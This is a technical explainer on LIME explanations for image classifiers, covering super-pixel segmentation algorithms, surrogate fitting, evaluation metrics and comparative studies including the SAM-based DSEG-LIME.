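# Explaining image classifiers with sparse linear models over super-pixels

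## How a super-pixel explanation is made

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "electric guitar" or "Labrador". A super-pixel explanation divides the picture into regions, called super-pixels, and gives each region a number for how much it raised or lowered one of these scores. To get the numbers, the method hides random sets of regions, records the classifier's score for each altered picture, and fits a small linear model to the results. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method as LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations.

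Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a picture of a dog with an acoustic guitar, which they ran through Inception, Google's image-recognition network. The three highest scores were 0.32 for electric guitar, 0.24 for acoustic guitar and 0.21 for Labrador. LIME explains one class at a time, so they made three explanations, each showing only ten super-pixels (K = 10) with the rest of the picture greyed out. The key region for "electric guitar" is the fretboard, which would explain the mistake, since both kinds of guitar have one. They took this as a reason to trust the network more, even though its top answer was wrong.

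Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) reprint the figure in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* and warn that looking plausible doesn't show that the explanations are sound. The warning is fair, because anyone who sees a highlighted fretboard will assume it explains the prediction, and would probably do so even if the network had also relied on something else. Ribeiro and colleagues did try a harder case, a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow, but the guitar picture by itself is only an illustration.

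### Why regions and not pixels

O'Reilly's *Explainability for Image Data*, a book chapter for practitioners, describes pixels as "rarely influential individually"; they matter through the edges, textures and patterns they form together.

Individual pixels are also poor units to switch on and off. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), whose rival method *RISE* also hides random parts of an image, give two reasons for not hiding pixels one by one. First, small scattered changes in pixel values can swing a classifier's score for no visible reason. Second, there are far too many combinations. An image of 224 by 224 has 50,176 pixels, which can be switched on and off in 2^50,176 ways. An image with 72 super-pixels still has 2^72 combinations, too many to score, but a linear model then has only 72 coefficients, and a thousand altered images are enough to begin estimating them.

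Ribeiro and colleagues argue that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, nobody can be expected to understand it, even if they can inspect every weight. An explanation that shows ten regions in place on the image is easy for a reader to take in.

A super-pixel explanation can express only what depends on whether regions are present or absent. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No list of super-pixels can convey the tint, because it belongs to the whole image. Petsiuk and colleagues add that the borders of the super-pixels may fall in the wrong places.

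### The five steps

*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes how the public LIME software works with its default settings. The defaults below come from that paper.

1. Segment the image. An algorithm groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into d super-pixels (the default algorithm is called quickshift). One of their example images comes apart into 72.

2. Draw the masks. A mask z is a list of d zeros and ones, where 1 means that a super-pixel stays visible and 0 that it is hidden. The software tosses a fair coin for every super-pixel and repeats this 1,000 times, so a typical mask hides about half the picture.

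3. Fill the holes. A classifier needs a complete image as its input, so something has to stand where the hidden region was. By default this fill is the region's own mean colour. The result is a masked image.

4. Score the masked images. The software runs the classifier f on each one and records the score for the class in question.

5. Fit the surrogate. This is a linear model that predicts the recorded score from the mask. Masked images that keep more of the original count for more in the fit, through a number called the locality weight. The software then highlights the super-pixels with the largest positive coefficients, usually five.

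Super-pixels with negative coefficients are evidence against the class. The software can show these in a second colour, though many published figures leave them out.

### What the fit minimises

Linear regression predicts a number by adding up contributions, which are chosen to minimize the squared errors. Suppose an image has three super-pixels and the fitted surrogate is g(z) = 0.02 + 0.20·z₁ + 0.08·z₂ − 0.03·z₃, where zᵢ is 1 if super-pixel i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. With the first two visible and the third hidden, the surrogate predicts a score of 0.02 + 0.20 + 0.08 = 0.30. The explanation reports the coefficient 0.20 for the first super-pixel.

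Now write xᵢ for the i-th masked image, zᵢ for its mask and πᵢ for its locality weight. The explanation is the model g that minimises

Σᵢ πᵢ · (f(xᵢ) − g(zᵢ))² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over all n masked images. The first part measures how badly the surrogate reproduces the classifier, with most attention to masked images close to the original. The second part, Ω, is a charge for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues kept the formula general: g could be a decision tree, for instance, and Ω its depth. For images they chose linear models and a blunt charge, zero as long as at most K coefficients differ from zero and infinite beyond that.

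A model with few non-zero coefficients is called sparse. With 72 super-pixels and K = 10, at least 62 coefficients are exactly zero. Finding the best such model is intractable, so Ribeiro and colleagues approximate it with a two-step fit they call K-Lasso. The default software instead uses ridge regression, where Ω grows with the sum of the squared coefficients. This pulls every coefficient towards zero without removing any. The explanations are short only because the software displays five regions, and the model still uses every region.

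The classifier's score is a probability between 0 and 1, but a linear model can return 1.1 or −0.05. Mucsányi and colleagues mention that one could instead fit the network's raw outputs, before it converts them into probabilities. The coefficients would then no longer describe changes in the probability itself, which is what most readers want to know.

A more serious limit is that the surrogate gives a region the same contribution regardless of which other regions are visible. If the classifier is strongly non-linear even on images close to the original, there may be no faithful linear explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues concede this, and suggest estimating how faithful the surrogate is on the masked images and showing the user that estimate.

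### How researchers score an explanation

Like many papers in this literature, *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) notes that explanations have no ground truth to compare them with. Researchers therefore use indirect measures, and three kinds are common.

Local fidelity is the agreement between surrogate and classifier on masked images. The usual measure is R², which equals 1 minus the surrogate's squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average score. For example, if four masked images score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the surrogate predicts 0.15, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.35, its squared errors add up to 0.01. Always guessing the average of 0.25 gives 0.05, so R² is 1 − 0.01/0.05 = 0.8. A weighted version counts each error in proportion to its locality weight. A high R² means that the linear model is a good summary of how the classifier treats masked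 images, but not necessarily of how it treats ordinary photographs.

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the insertion and deletion tests. The deletion test removes pixels from the image, starting with those the explanation ranks as most important, and records the classifier's score as it falls. The result is the area under the curve of score against the fraction of pixels removed, and lower is better. For example, if an image has four regions of equal size and removing them in order takes the score from 0.8 to 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0, the area is 0.175. A worse ordering, with scores of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, has an area of 0.475. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* cites a striking case from the RISE experiments, in which hiding about 4% of an image's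 pixels changed the classification.

Petsiuk and colleagues tested LIME on the ImageNet validation images with ResNet-50, a standard network, and it scored 0.1217 on deletion and 0.6940 on insertion. Their own method did better on both, at 0.1076 and 0.7267. But they used 8,000 masked images per explanation for their method and only 1,000 for LIME, so some of the gap may come from the extra images. Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal signals, did slightly worse than LIME on both, at 0.1232 and 0.6766.

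The scores from these tests also depend on the fill they use. Petsiuk and colleagues started insertion from a blurred image because a classifier can mistake an oval patch restored on a plain background for a balloon. For deletion they used a constant colour because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings.

Consistency is the agreement between repeated runs on the same image and segmentation, with only the random masks changing. If one run picks regions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the next picks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9, they agree on four out of five. A finer measure is Kendall's W, which compares whole rankings and goes from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical order. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, explained each of 100 ImageNet photographs ten times with default LIME and found an average W of 0.889 among the ten strongest super-pixels,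 which is fairly good. But *Interpretable breast cancer classification using CNNs on mammographic images* (2024) reports substantial differences between runs of LIME, and shows five runs on a single mammogram as an example.

### What it costs to run

LIME only has to submit images to the classifier and read the scores. It does not need access to weights or gradients, so the same procedure works on a neural network, a random forest or any other classifier that returns a score. LIME must run the classifier on every masked image, so its running time depends on the number of masked images and how long the classifier takes per image, but not on the size of the training set.

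In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed around ten minutes to explain one Inception prediction. Ten years later, Lindl and colleagues measured an average of 4.43 seconds with default settings, using the newer InceptionV3 network and an NVIDIA L40 graphics processor. This is about 135 times faster, but the network and hardware were different, so the ratio is weak evidence about the method's speed.

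*Underwater SONAR Image Classification and Analysis using LIME-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports slower timings of 31.61 seconds with 500 masked images and 66.83 seconds with 1,000. That is 63 and 67 milliseconds per masked image, so the time grows almost in proportion to the number of masked images.

Methods that look inside the network are much faster. In the mammography study, LIME took 50.5 seconds per image and Grad-CAM took 0.29. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a benchmark on aerial and satellite images, reports 28.63 seconds for LIME, compared with 0.26 for DeepLIFT and 0.38 for LRP, two methods that trace a score back through the network's layers. Half a minute is acceptable for someone with a few puzzling predictions and no access to the model's internals, but explaining 100,000 images at that speed would take about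 a month on one machine.

### The method in 2025 and 2026

LIME is old by machine learning standards but still heavily used. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted 21,343 papers citing the original LIME paper by January 2025. Their survey sorts complaints about LIME into five classes: explanations that are not local enough, surrogates that do not match the classifier, results that users find hard to read, results that change from run to run, and slowness.

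The survey's main table lists 48 variants. Twenty-three are meant to make the surrogate match the classifier more closely and twenty to improve stability, with eleven counted in both groups. Only three are meant to improve running time. Most of the variants have little to do with images. Six are for images alone, and nine more are meant to work on images, text and tables.

It is hard to tell which of these variants improve on LIME. Knab and colleagues found no public code for half of the work they covered. Many papers compare their variant only with the original LIME, and those that include another variant tend to pick S-LIME or BayLIME because the code for these two is available. There is no standard set of tests, and user studies differ in size and task. Claims to have beaten LIME are common, but they don't mean very much until someone has tested the variants against each other.

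Researchers were still changing and testing individual steps of the original procedure in 2026. Lindl and colleagues kept four of the five steps and changed the fill, using a generative model to paint plausible content into the hidden regions. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (September 2026) focuses on the segmentation and tests it on a ResNet-50 trained to classify documents. Its version of LIME turns hidden regions black instead of giving them their mean colour, sets Ω to zero, and uses between 100 and 8,000 masked images. Results reported for LIME can therefore come from procedures that share little more than the order of their steps.

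## Segmenting an image by colour and position

LIME can only give coefficients to the regions that the segmentation produces. If one super-pixel covers a dog's ear and the lawn behind it, masking cannot reveal which of the two the classifier used, because they are always shown or hidden together. Laguna, Heidenreich and colleagues make this point about large super-pixels in general in *ExpLIMEable*. Their tool for brain scans lets the user try four algorithms on the same image: quickshift, SLIC, Felzenszwalb-Huttenlocher and watershed. All four are standard choices and come with scikit-image, an open-source image library for Python.

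The four segmentation methods group pixels by position and colour alone. They don't use the classifier or recognise objects such as dogs. Quickshift and SLIC usually measure colour in the Lab system, which describes it by lightness, a green-red value and a blue-yellow value. Distances in Lab roughly match how different two colours look to people, and black and white are 100 apart. If we add a pixel's row and column to these three colour values, it becomes a point in a five-dimensional space.

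### Quickshift

Garreau (2022), in *How to scale hyperparameters for quickshift image segmentation*, sets out the scikit-image version, which is the one LIME calls. It starts by computing a density for every pixel, which is high if many nearby pixels have a similar colour. For pixel i, let s be the distance in position to another pixel j, and c the distance in colour. The density is

P(i) = Σⱼ exp(−(s² + c²) / 2h²)

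where h is a setting called the kernel size. A neighbour of the same colour adds almost 1 to the sum, and a distant or differently coloured pixel adds almost nothing. The sum covers a square window that reaches 3h pixels in each direction.

Quickshift then links each pixel to the nearest denser pixel in its window, again measuring distance by both position and colour. Following these links from any pixel leads to a peak, a pixel with no denser pixel in its window. The algorithm then cuts every link longer than a set maximum distance, and each group of pixels that are still connected forms one super-pixel.

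Raising the kernel size or the maximum distance gives fewer, larger regions. A third setting, the ratio, first multiplies the colour values. VLFeat's *Quick shift superpixels*, a tutorial from another image library, explains that a larger ratio gives colour more importance relative to position. No setting controls the number of regions, so the user has to run the algorithm to find out how many there are.

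Snyk's *lime.wrappers.scikit image.SegmentationAlgorithm* reproduces LIME's source code, which sets the kernel size to 4, the maximum distance to 200 and the ratio to 0.2. The scikit-image defaults are 5, 10 and 1.0, according to pydocs' *quickshift*. A ratio of 0.2 shrinks all colour differences to a fifth, so position matters much more in LIME.

The maximum distance of 200 is so large that the cutting step has practically no effect. With a kernel size of 4, the window extends 12 pixels each way, so its corners are about 17 pixels from the centre. A link would need a colour difference of almost 1,000 Lab units to be longer than 200. According to VLFeat, an infinite maximum distance can let the links form a single tree, which would make the whole image one super-pixel. LIME gets many super-pixels only because scikit-image doesn't search for denser pixels outside the window.

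This also lets us estimate how many regions LIME will find in a featureless area. Garreau analyses a patch of one colour with a little camera noise. The noise varies the densities slightly at random, so every pixel has about the same chance of being the densest in its window. At LIME's settings the window holds 25 × 25 = 625 pixels, so about one pixel in 625 is a peak, and each peak gets its own super-pixel. A blank wall of 224 by 224 pixels would be split into about 80 regions. The proof is for a slightly simplified quickshift that ignores colour when it measures the length of links, but Garreau also shows the effect in a photograph, where the scikit-image defaults split one fairly even rectangle into 56 pieces.

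If a classifier relies on a large blue sky that is split into fragments like these, the sky's contribution may be spread over dozens of coefficients, each too small to be among the five that LIME highlights.

The same reasoning gives the rule that the number of regions grows in proportion to the area of the image and falls with the square of the kernel size. Garreau checked it on 748 ImageNet photographs with large flat areas, 544 street scenes from Berlin and 500 images from Pascal VOC, a standard collection of photographs. With no maximum distance, which is in effect LIME's setting, doubling the kernel size divided the number of regions by 3.7 or 3.8 on average, where the rule predicts 4. The rule is poor when kernel size and maximum distance are both doubled from the scikit-image defaults, since the number then fell by a factor of between 8 and 16. A LIME user who moves to images twice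 as wide and high should therefore expect about four times as many super-pixels, unless they double the kernel size. In Garreau's example, a half-size picture had 20 regions and the full-size one 87, and doubling the kernel size reduced this to 19.

Quickshift is much better at strong borders. Garreau proves that where two flat patches of clearly different colours meet, the density very probably rises away from the border on both sides. The links then point away from the border, and no super-pixel crosses it. The proof requires a kernel size of at least 5 and a colour difference of at least three times the kernel size. The minimum difference is therefore 15 Lab units with the scikit-image ratio of 1.0, but 75 with LIME's ratio of 0.2, or three quarters of the way from black to white. Quickshift may well find weaker borders, but the proof does not cover them, and many of the borders that matter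 in a medical scan are between similar greys.

To break ties, scikit-image adds a tiny amount of random noise to the densities, and LIME draws a new random seed for this noise unless the user fixes one. Exact ties are probably rare in photographs, but in a drawing or a cleaned-up scan, most pixels within an area of exactly one colour tie, and the noise alone determines where the borders go there. Two runs on the same image can then have different super-pixels as well as different masks.

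### SLIC

SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering) lets the user request a specific number of regions. It is a local version of k-means, which groups points by repeatedly assigning each one to the nearest of several centres and then moving each centre to the average of its points.

For d regions in an image of N pixels, SLIC places d centres on a regular grid with spacing S = √(N/d). For 50 regions in an image of 224 by 224, S is about 32 pixels. Each centre then moves to the pixel with the lowest gradient in the 3 by 3 square around it, which keeps it from starting on an edge. After that, every pixel joins the centre for which the distance D is smallest. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, give the formula as

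D = √(c² + m² · (s/S)²)

where c and s are the distances in colour and position from the pixel to the centre, and m is the compactness. SLIC replaces each centre by the average colour and position of its pixels and repeats the assignment until the centres have almost stopped moving. Stray pieces that have become separated from their region go to a neighbouring one at the end.

The algorithm compares each centre only with pixels in a square of side 2S around it. The running time therefore depends on the number of pixels and hardly at all on the number of regions.

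Cao, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A Novel Explainable Artificial Intelligence Model in Image Classification problem*, use a simpler form that adds the colour and position distances, D = c + (m/S) · s. They set m between 1 and 20, with a default of 10. In both versions m balances colour against position, but the formulas differ, so a value chosen for one is only a rough guide for the other.

A low m gives ragged regions that follow the picture, and a high m makes them close to square tiles. For example, suppose S = 32 and a pixel lies between two centres. Centre A is 16 pixels away and differs by 20 in colour, while centre B is 24 pixels away and differs by 5. With m = 10, the first formula gives D = 20.6 for A and 9.0 for B, so the pixel joins B, which is closer in colour. With m = 40, D is 28.3 for A and 30.4 for B, so the pixel joins A, which is closer in position.

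SLIC makes super-pixels of roughly the same size across the image. This keeps it from breaking up a blank wall more finely than the rest, but one size doesn't suit every object. With S = 32, a bird's eye six pixels wide will usually share a super-pixel with the feathers around it, and a large dog will be split into several pieces, with borders crossing its body where there is no visible edge. High compactness makes both problems worse because the borders then respond less to colour.

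### Felzenszwalb-Huttenlocher

The algorithm of Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher starts from the opposite end and builds regions by merging. It treats the image as a graph in which every pixel is a node, with edges to its neighbours. Each edge has a weight w, the difference in colour between its two pixels. At the start every pixel is a region of its own. The algorithm then goes through the edges from the smallest weight to the largest, and whenever an edge connects two different regions A and B, it merges them if

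w ≤ min( Int(A) + scale/|A| , Int(B) + scale/|B| )

Here |A| is the number of pixels in A. Int(A), the internal variation of A, is the largest weight in its minimum spanning tree, which is the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all the pixels in A. Int(A) is zero for a single pixel. A colour step counts as a border only if it is large compared with the steps inside the regions, so a small step will separate two smooth walls but not two patches of gravel.

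Without the scale term, a new region would never merge with anything, because it has no internal variation yet. Suppose scale is 250, and an edge of weight 5 joins region A, with 100 pixels and Int(A) = 3, to region B, with 1,000 pixels and Int(B) = 4. The two limits are 3 + 250/100 = 5.5 and 4 + 250/1,000 = 4.25. The edge's weight is above the lower limit, so the regions stay separate. If B had 50 pixels, its limit would be 4 + 250/50 = 9, the lower limit would be 5.5, and the two would merge.

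A higher scale gives larger regions. According to the scikit-image documentation, this is the parameter k in the original paper. The function first blurs the image by an amount set by sigma, and it absorbs fragments smaller than min_size pixels. Nothing sets the number of regions or makes them regular.

VisuaLIME's *Image Segmentation*, a guide to a separate Python implementation of LIME, calls this the easiest of the four methods to tune and says that its regions tend to be close to human perception. But a badly chosen scale can give "an unintelligible maze". The guide also warns that the regions differ so much in size that hiding one may remove an eye or half the landscape. It therefore recommends measuring how close a masked image is to the original by comparing the images themselves rather than the masks.

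The merging rule can wrongly join two regions, because the decision to merge A and B depends on the weakest edge between them, which comes up first. One soft spot in an otherwise sharp outline, such as a grey dog's paw on grey pavement, may be enough to join the dog to the street. Blurring the image beforehand removes some tiny fragments but can also create such soft spots.

### Compact watershed and the plain grid

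Watershed segmentation works on a gradient image, in which each pixel's value measures how sharply the picture changes at that point. If we treat these values as heights, edges become ridges and uniform areas become valleys. The algorithm places markers on this landscape and floods it from each one. The area flooded from one marker is one super-pixel, and the borders are where two floods meet, usually along a ridge.

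The software implements the flood with a priority queue, which starts with the neighbours of all marked pixels. It repeatedly removes the pixel with the lowest gradient, gives it the label of the flood that reached it, and adds its unlabelled neighbours to the queue. The compact version also counts the distance from the marker, so that a flood can't run far along a narrow valley while neighbouring floods stay small.

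The user chooses the number of markers, which sets the number of regions, and a compactness value, which sets how regular they are. Every marker produces a region even if there is nothing at that spot, so flat areas again have arbitrary borders. An object without a marker gets flooded from outside and joins the background. VisuaLIME computes the gradient from a grey copy of the image, so a red berry among green leaves of the same brightness has no ridge around it, even though a person would see it easily.

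The simplest segmentation is a plain grid, which can, for example, cut a 224 by 224 image into 49 squares of 32 by 32 pixels. The user sets the exact number of regions, all regions are the same size, and the borders are the same for every image and every run. Because the borders don't depend on the image's content, they cut through objects, and most squares along an outline contain some background. SLIC produces something close to a grid when its compactness is very high. A grid is a useful baseline for the other methods, since a more complex segmentation that does no better than equal squares doesn't justify its extra settings.

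### What different libraries choose

Two people who ran LIME with default settings may have used different segmentations, because the default depends on the implementation. The original software uses quickshift, and so does Xplique, another explanation library, according to deel-ai's *LIME*. VisuaLIME uses SLIC. The R version of LIME takes a number of super-pixels and a weight as settings. Raising the weight makes the super-pixels more compact, according to *plot image*.

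The settings also differ. VisuaLIME sets SLIC's target to 250 regions and its compactness to only 2. If the user selects quickshift instead, VisuaLIME uses a kernel size of 5, a maximum distance of 6 and a ratio of 0.7, compared with 4, 200 and 0.2 in LIME. VisuaLIME also scores only 64 masked images by default, and 64 scores alone can't determine 250 coefficients.

### A comparison on malaria cells

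Schallner and colleagues made an early attempt to measure how much the choice of segmentation method matters. Using a balanced set of 26,758 microscope images, they trained a ResNet-50 to tell infected from healthy blood cells, and it reached 96.4% accuracy on the test set. They then took 100 test images of infected cells, each with a single visible sign of malaria. The network classified 85 of them correctly, and the comparison uses only those.

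The reference is the area they marked by hand as most relevant to the diagnosis. They don't report how many people marked it or whether any had medical training. The explanation is the single super-pixel with the highest coefficient (K = 1). The score is the Jaccard coefficient, which is the area that the explanation and reference share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.

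| Segmentation | Mean overlap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, LIME's default | 0.523 | 0.215 |
| Felzenszwalb-Huttenlocher | 0.856 | 0.183 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.888 | 0.055 |
| SLIC | 0.964 | 0.012 |
| Compact watershed | 0.979 | 0.006 |

Schallner and colleagues conclude that algorithms other than quickshift are more suitable for LIME, but their results support a weaker claim. For every row except the default, they chose settings that maximised the same score the table reports, and they mention no separate images for tuning. The largest gain in the table came from tuning quickshift, which raised the mean from 0.523 to 0.888. Replacing tuned quickshift with compact watershed added only another 0.09.

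The top scores are also suspiciously high. If a round spot has a radius of 10 pixels and the explanation is one pixel too wide all the way round, the Jaccard coefficient is only 100/121, or 0.83. For a single super-pixel to average 0.979 over 85 cells, with almost no variation, it would have to follow the hand-drawn outline to within a fraction of a pixel every time. The calculation may have counted background pixels as agreement when neither the explanation nor the hand-drawn outline included them. If the parasite covers 3% of the image, marking nothing would then score 0.97, and small super-pixels would have an advantage. Schallner and colleagues describe the compact watershed regions as very small. They don't print their formula, so this is only a guess, but I wouldn't put much weight on the order of the top rows.

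Even without this doubt, a match with human marking is indirect evidence about the classifier. If LIME gives the highest coefficient to the parasite, then hiding the parasite probably changed the classifier's output more than hiding other regions did. But the marking records where a person would look. If the network had relied on the colour of the stain elsewhere in the cell, a faithful explanation would have highlighted that area and matched the marking poorly. A segmentation with no region shaped like the parasite can't match well either, whatever the network does. The match therefore depends on the shape of the regions as well as the behaviour of the classifier, and tuning the segmentation to increase it mostly improves the shape.

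Schallner and colleagues expect compact watershed to do worse on large, uneven features, where Felzenszwalb-Huttenlocher might do better. They had planned a second test on photographs of healthy and stressed tobacco plants, but only 81 of the 700 images showed stressed plants. The network reached 91% accuracy in training but 50% on the test set, so they dropped the second test. This was sensible, since there is little point in checking whether a network uses the right part of a leaf if it can't classify the plants.

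### A larger test on chest X-rays

Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar (2024), in *Evaluating the quality of visual explanations on chest X-ray images*, ran a similar comparison with more images. They trained an InceptionV3 network on one collection of chest X-rays and explained its predictions on 2,000 images from another, in which radiologists had drawn boxes around the abnormalities. They used 3,000 masked images for each explanation and averaged the results over explanations with one, two and four super-pixels.

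They chose the Jensen-Shannon divergence as their main measure. It compares two maps as if they were probability distributions, and lower values are better. They decided against the Jaccard coefficient because it gives 0 to any explanation that misses the radiologist's box, whether the explanation lies just outside the box or in the other lung.

For the network's top prediction, tuned SLIC scored 0.558, tuned Felzenszwalb-Huttenlocher 0.559 and tuned quickshift 0.607. With default settings the scores were 0.576, 0.565 and 0.619. Quickshift also scored worst for the second and third predictions, with or without tuning. The gap between SLIC and Felzenszwalb-Huttenlocher is too small to mean much, especially as the order reverses with default settings.

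Tuning made far less difference here than on the malaria cells, and the settings may explain why. Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar tuned the settings on 50 images and chose a kernel size of 4 for quickshift, which is LIME's default. Their maximum distance of 100 is still too large to cut any links in a grey image. In effect, they only changed the ratio from 0.2 to 0.6 and added a little blur. For SLIC they chose 50 regions, heavy blur and a compactness of 80, which makes the regions nearly square.

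The algorithms probably also differed in the size of their regions. At InceptionV3's usual input size of 299 by 299 pixels, quickshift with a kernel size of 4 would divide a featureless image into about 140 regions, nearly three times as many as SLIC's 50. Abnormalities such as an enlarged heart fill a large box, and one to four large regions will cover more of it than one to four small ones. Quickshift may have done worse because its regions were too small for the boxes, which a larger kernel size could have corrected.

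Both medical studies are evidence against LIME's default segmentation, but both score explanations by how well they match what a person marked. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* compares quickshift and SLIC on scanned documents without relying on human marking, and its results are mixed. SLIC was more consistent between runs (a rank correlation of 0.79 against 0.43) and did better on insertion, while quickshift had higher local fidelity (an R² of 0.39 against 0.22) and a slightly better deletion score.

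## Segmenting an image by objects or page layout

Colour and position are often enough to find an edge, but not to group a dog's black ears and white chest as parts of the same animal. Two newer approaches segment the image by its contents. For photographs, a second neural network outlines the objects. For scanned documents, text-recognition software draws a box around each piece of text. The later steps of LIME stay the same.

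### How DSEG-LIME outlines objects

In *Beyond Pixels*, Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) replace the usual segmentation algorithm with Segment Anything (SAM), a large network that outlines objects of almost any kind. They call the result DSEG-LIME, for data-driven segmentation. SAM is separate from the classifier and supplies only the segment borders.

SAM can outline an object that a user points at. DSEG-LIME works without a user, so it prompts SAM with a grid of 32 by 32 points over the image. LIME needs each pixel to belong to exactly one region, but the regions SAM proposes don't yet meet this requirement. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, point out that SAM removes duplicates only by comparing bounding boxes, so many proposals overlap, and that SAM doesn't record which regions are parts of others. For example, SAM may propose a car, its door and the door's window as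 separate regions, and leave some of the road out of every proposal.

Knab and colleagues first drop every proposal smaller than 500 pixels (about 22 by 22). They tried limits from 100 to 2,000 pixels and found that a higher limit gives fewer regions but leaves more of the image uncovered.

They then work out which proposals are parts of others. For two proposals A and B they compute

overlap(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |B|

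which is the share of B that lies inside A. If it is above a set threshold, B counts as a part of A. Suppose an airliner covers 20,000 pixels and one of its engines 1,200, of which 1,140 lie inside the airliner's outline. The overlap is 1,140/1,200 = 0.95 in one direction and 1,140/20,000 = 0.057 in the other, so the engine is part of the airliner and not the reverse. The algorithm links all proposals in this way and prunes the links until only one path leads from a proposal to each of its parts. The result is a tree with whole objects at the top and smaller and smaller parts below.

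The first explanation uses only the top level. Any pixels still uncovered go to the nearest region. Knab and colleagues admit that this makes the objects less distinct. For example, a strip of sky beside the airliner may end up in the airliner's region.

If a user wants more detail, DSEG-LIME can replace the k regions with the highest coefficients with their parts and run LIME again. In one example, the first run highlights an airliner and the second its fuselage. The paper's text and pseudocode differ on how to handle the rest of the image. In the text, the other top-level regions stay in the second run. The pseudocode keeps only the parts and assigns all remaining pixels to the nearest part. Taken literally, this would put the sky in the same region as the wings.

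### Scores on photographs

Knab and colleagues used 100 images, three of them made with the image generator DALL-E, and explained the predictions of four classifiers. Each explanation used 256 masked images and showed at most three regions. They adjusted the colour-based algorithms to produce about as many regions as SAM, roughly 21 per image. This controls for region size, a factor that may have skewed the chest X-ray comparison.

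Two of their checks are easy to interpret. One shows the classifier only the highlighted regions and counts how many of the 100 predictions survive. The other hides the highlighted regions, all at once, and counts how many predictions change. Higher is better for both. These are the results for plain LIME with SAM and with SLIC:

| Classifier | Survive, SAM | Survive, SLIC | Change, SAM | Change, SLIC |
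|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB4 | 77 | 74 | 72 | 39 |
| ResNet-101 | 48 | 42 | 56 | 40 |
| ViT-384 | 37 | 27 | 82 | 74 |
| ConvNext | 46 | 43 | 67 | 64 |

SAM's only large gain is on EfficientNetB4, where hiding the explanation changed 72 predictions, compared with 44 for watershed, the best colour-based method. But watershed did slightly better than SAM on the other check, with 79 predictions unchanged. On ConvNext, SAM's lead over SLIC is three images out of 100, which could easily be chance.

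Some of the gain comes directly from using whole objects as regions. If a dog is a single region, hiding an explanation that includes it removes the whole dog. If SLIC cuts the same dog into six pieces, an explanation with at most three regions leaves at least three of them in view, and the classifier may still recognise the dog. The results at the second level of the tree, where the regions are parts of objects, are consistent with this. Hiding the explanation changed only 45 of EfficientNetB4's predictions, and showing it alone preserved 63, fewer than SLIC's 74.

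In a version of the deletion test that stops once the prediction changes, plain LIME did worse with SAM (1.12) than with SLIC (0.81) or watershed (0.79), though better than with quickshift (1.57). The variants S-LIME, GLIME and BayLIME scored between 0.44 and 0.50 with the same SAM regions, but still 0.81 or 0.82 with SLIC. The same drop occurs with the other three classifiers, and Knab and colleagues don't explain it. The variants hardly change any of the other scores, so the drop may come from how the test handles plain LIME rather than from better explanations.

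SAM also did little to stabilise the coefficients. Over 16 repeated runs with EfficientNetB4, their average standard deviation was 0.010 with SAM and 0.011 or 0.012 with the colour-based methods. On ResNet-101, it was slightly higher with SAM, at 0.021 compared with 0.018 or 0.019.

DSEG-LIME took 28.5 seconds per image on EfficientNetB4, compared with 16.1 for SLIC. Another method, Explain Any Concept, combines SAM's regions with Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a result fairly among its contributors. On 50 images with a ResNet, hiding the regions it highlighted changed 38 predictions, compared with 27 for DSEG-LIME. However, it took 327 seconds per image, compared with 8 for DSEG-LIME, and it doesn't work with every classifier.

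### What the user study measured

Knab and colleagues also asked 87 people to rank five explanations for each of 20 images. They recruited 59 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and the other 28 lived or worked near the research group. The best explanation received five points and the worst received one. DSEG-LIME averaged 4.16, Felzenszwalb-Huttenlocher 3.25, SLIC 3.01, watershed 2.59 and quickshift 1.99. DSEG-LIME came first in 1,042 of the 1,740 rankings, or 60%.

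This is a clear preference, but the participants couldn't judge whether an explanation was faithful to the classifier, because they had no information about how it behaved. They were asked which pictures "best explain the concept", followed by the predicted class. If the concept is "airplane" and one picture shows exactly the airplane, most people will choose it, whether or not the classifier relied on the runway.

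Rashid and colleagues ran a smaller study of their own method, with 20 graduate students and four images. The students ranked it first in 41 of 80 cases, and its average rank was 1.79, ahead of 2.41 for Grad-CAM and 2.56 for LIME. They said they preferred it for its clear, crisp presentation. The method forms its regions from colour and shape, without an object-recognition network, so people seem to like clean outlines whether or not object recognition produced them.

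### When the outlines fail

DSEG-LIME cannot single out an object that SAM misses. In one test case, a hermit crab sits on sand of a similar colour, and SAM returns the whole image as a single region. Each mask then shows or hides the whole image, so LIME has no regions to compare. SLIC still divides the image, so LIME can produce an explanation from those regions. Knab and colleagues expect SAM to do worse than ordinary segmentation algorithms in fields where recognising the important features takes specialist knowledge.

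Results also depend on the segmentation network. Knab and colleagues tried DETR, an object detector that can also outline what it finds, on 50 images. Explanations using its regions were about twice as large as those using SLIC's, and the regions often didn't match anything a person would recognise. SAM 2, the successor to SAM, gave better regions on some difficult images, but Knab and colleagues found that adjusting SAM's settings could give similar results.

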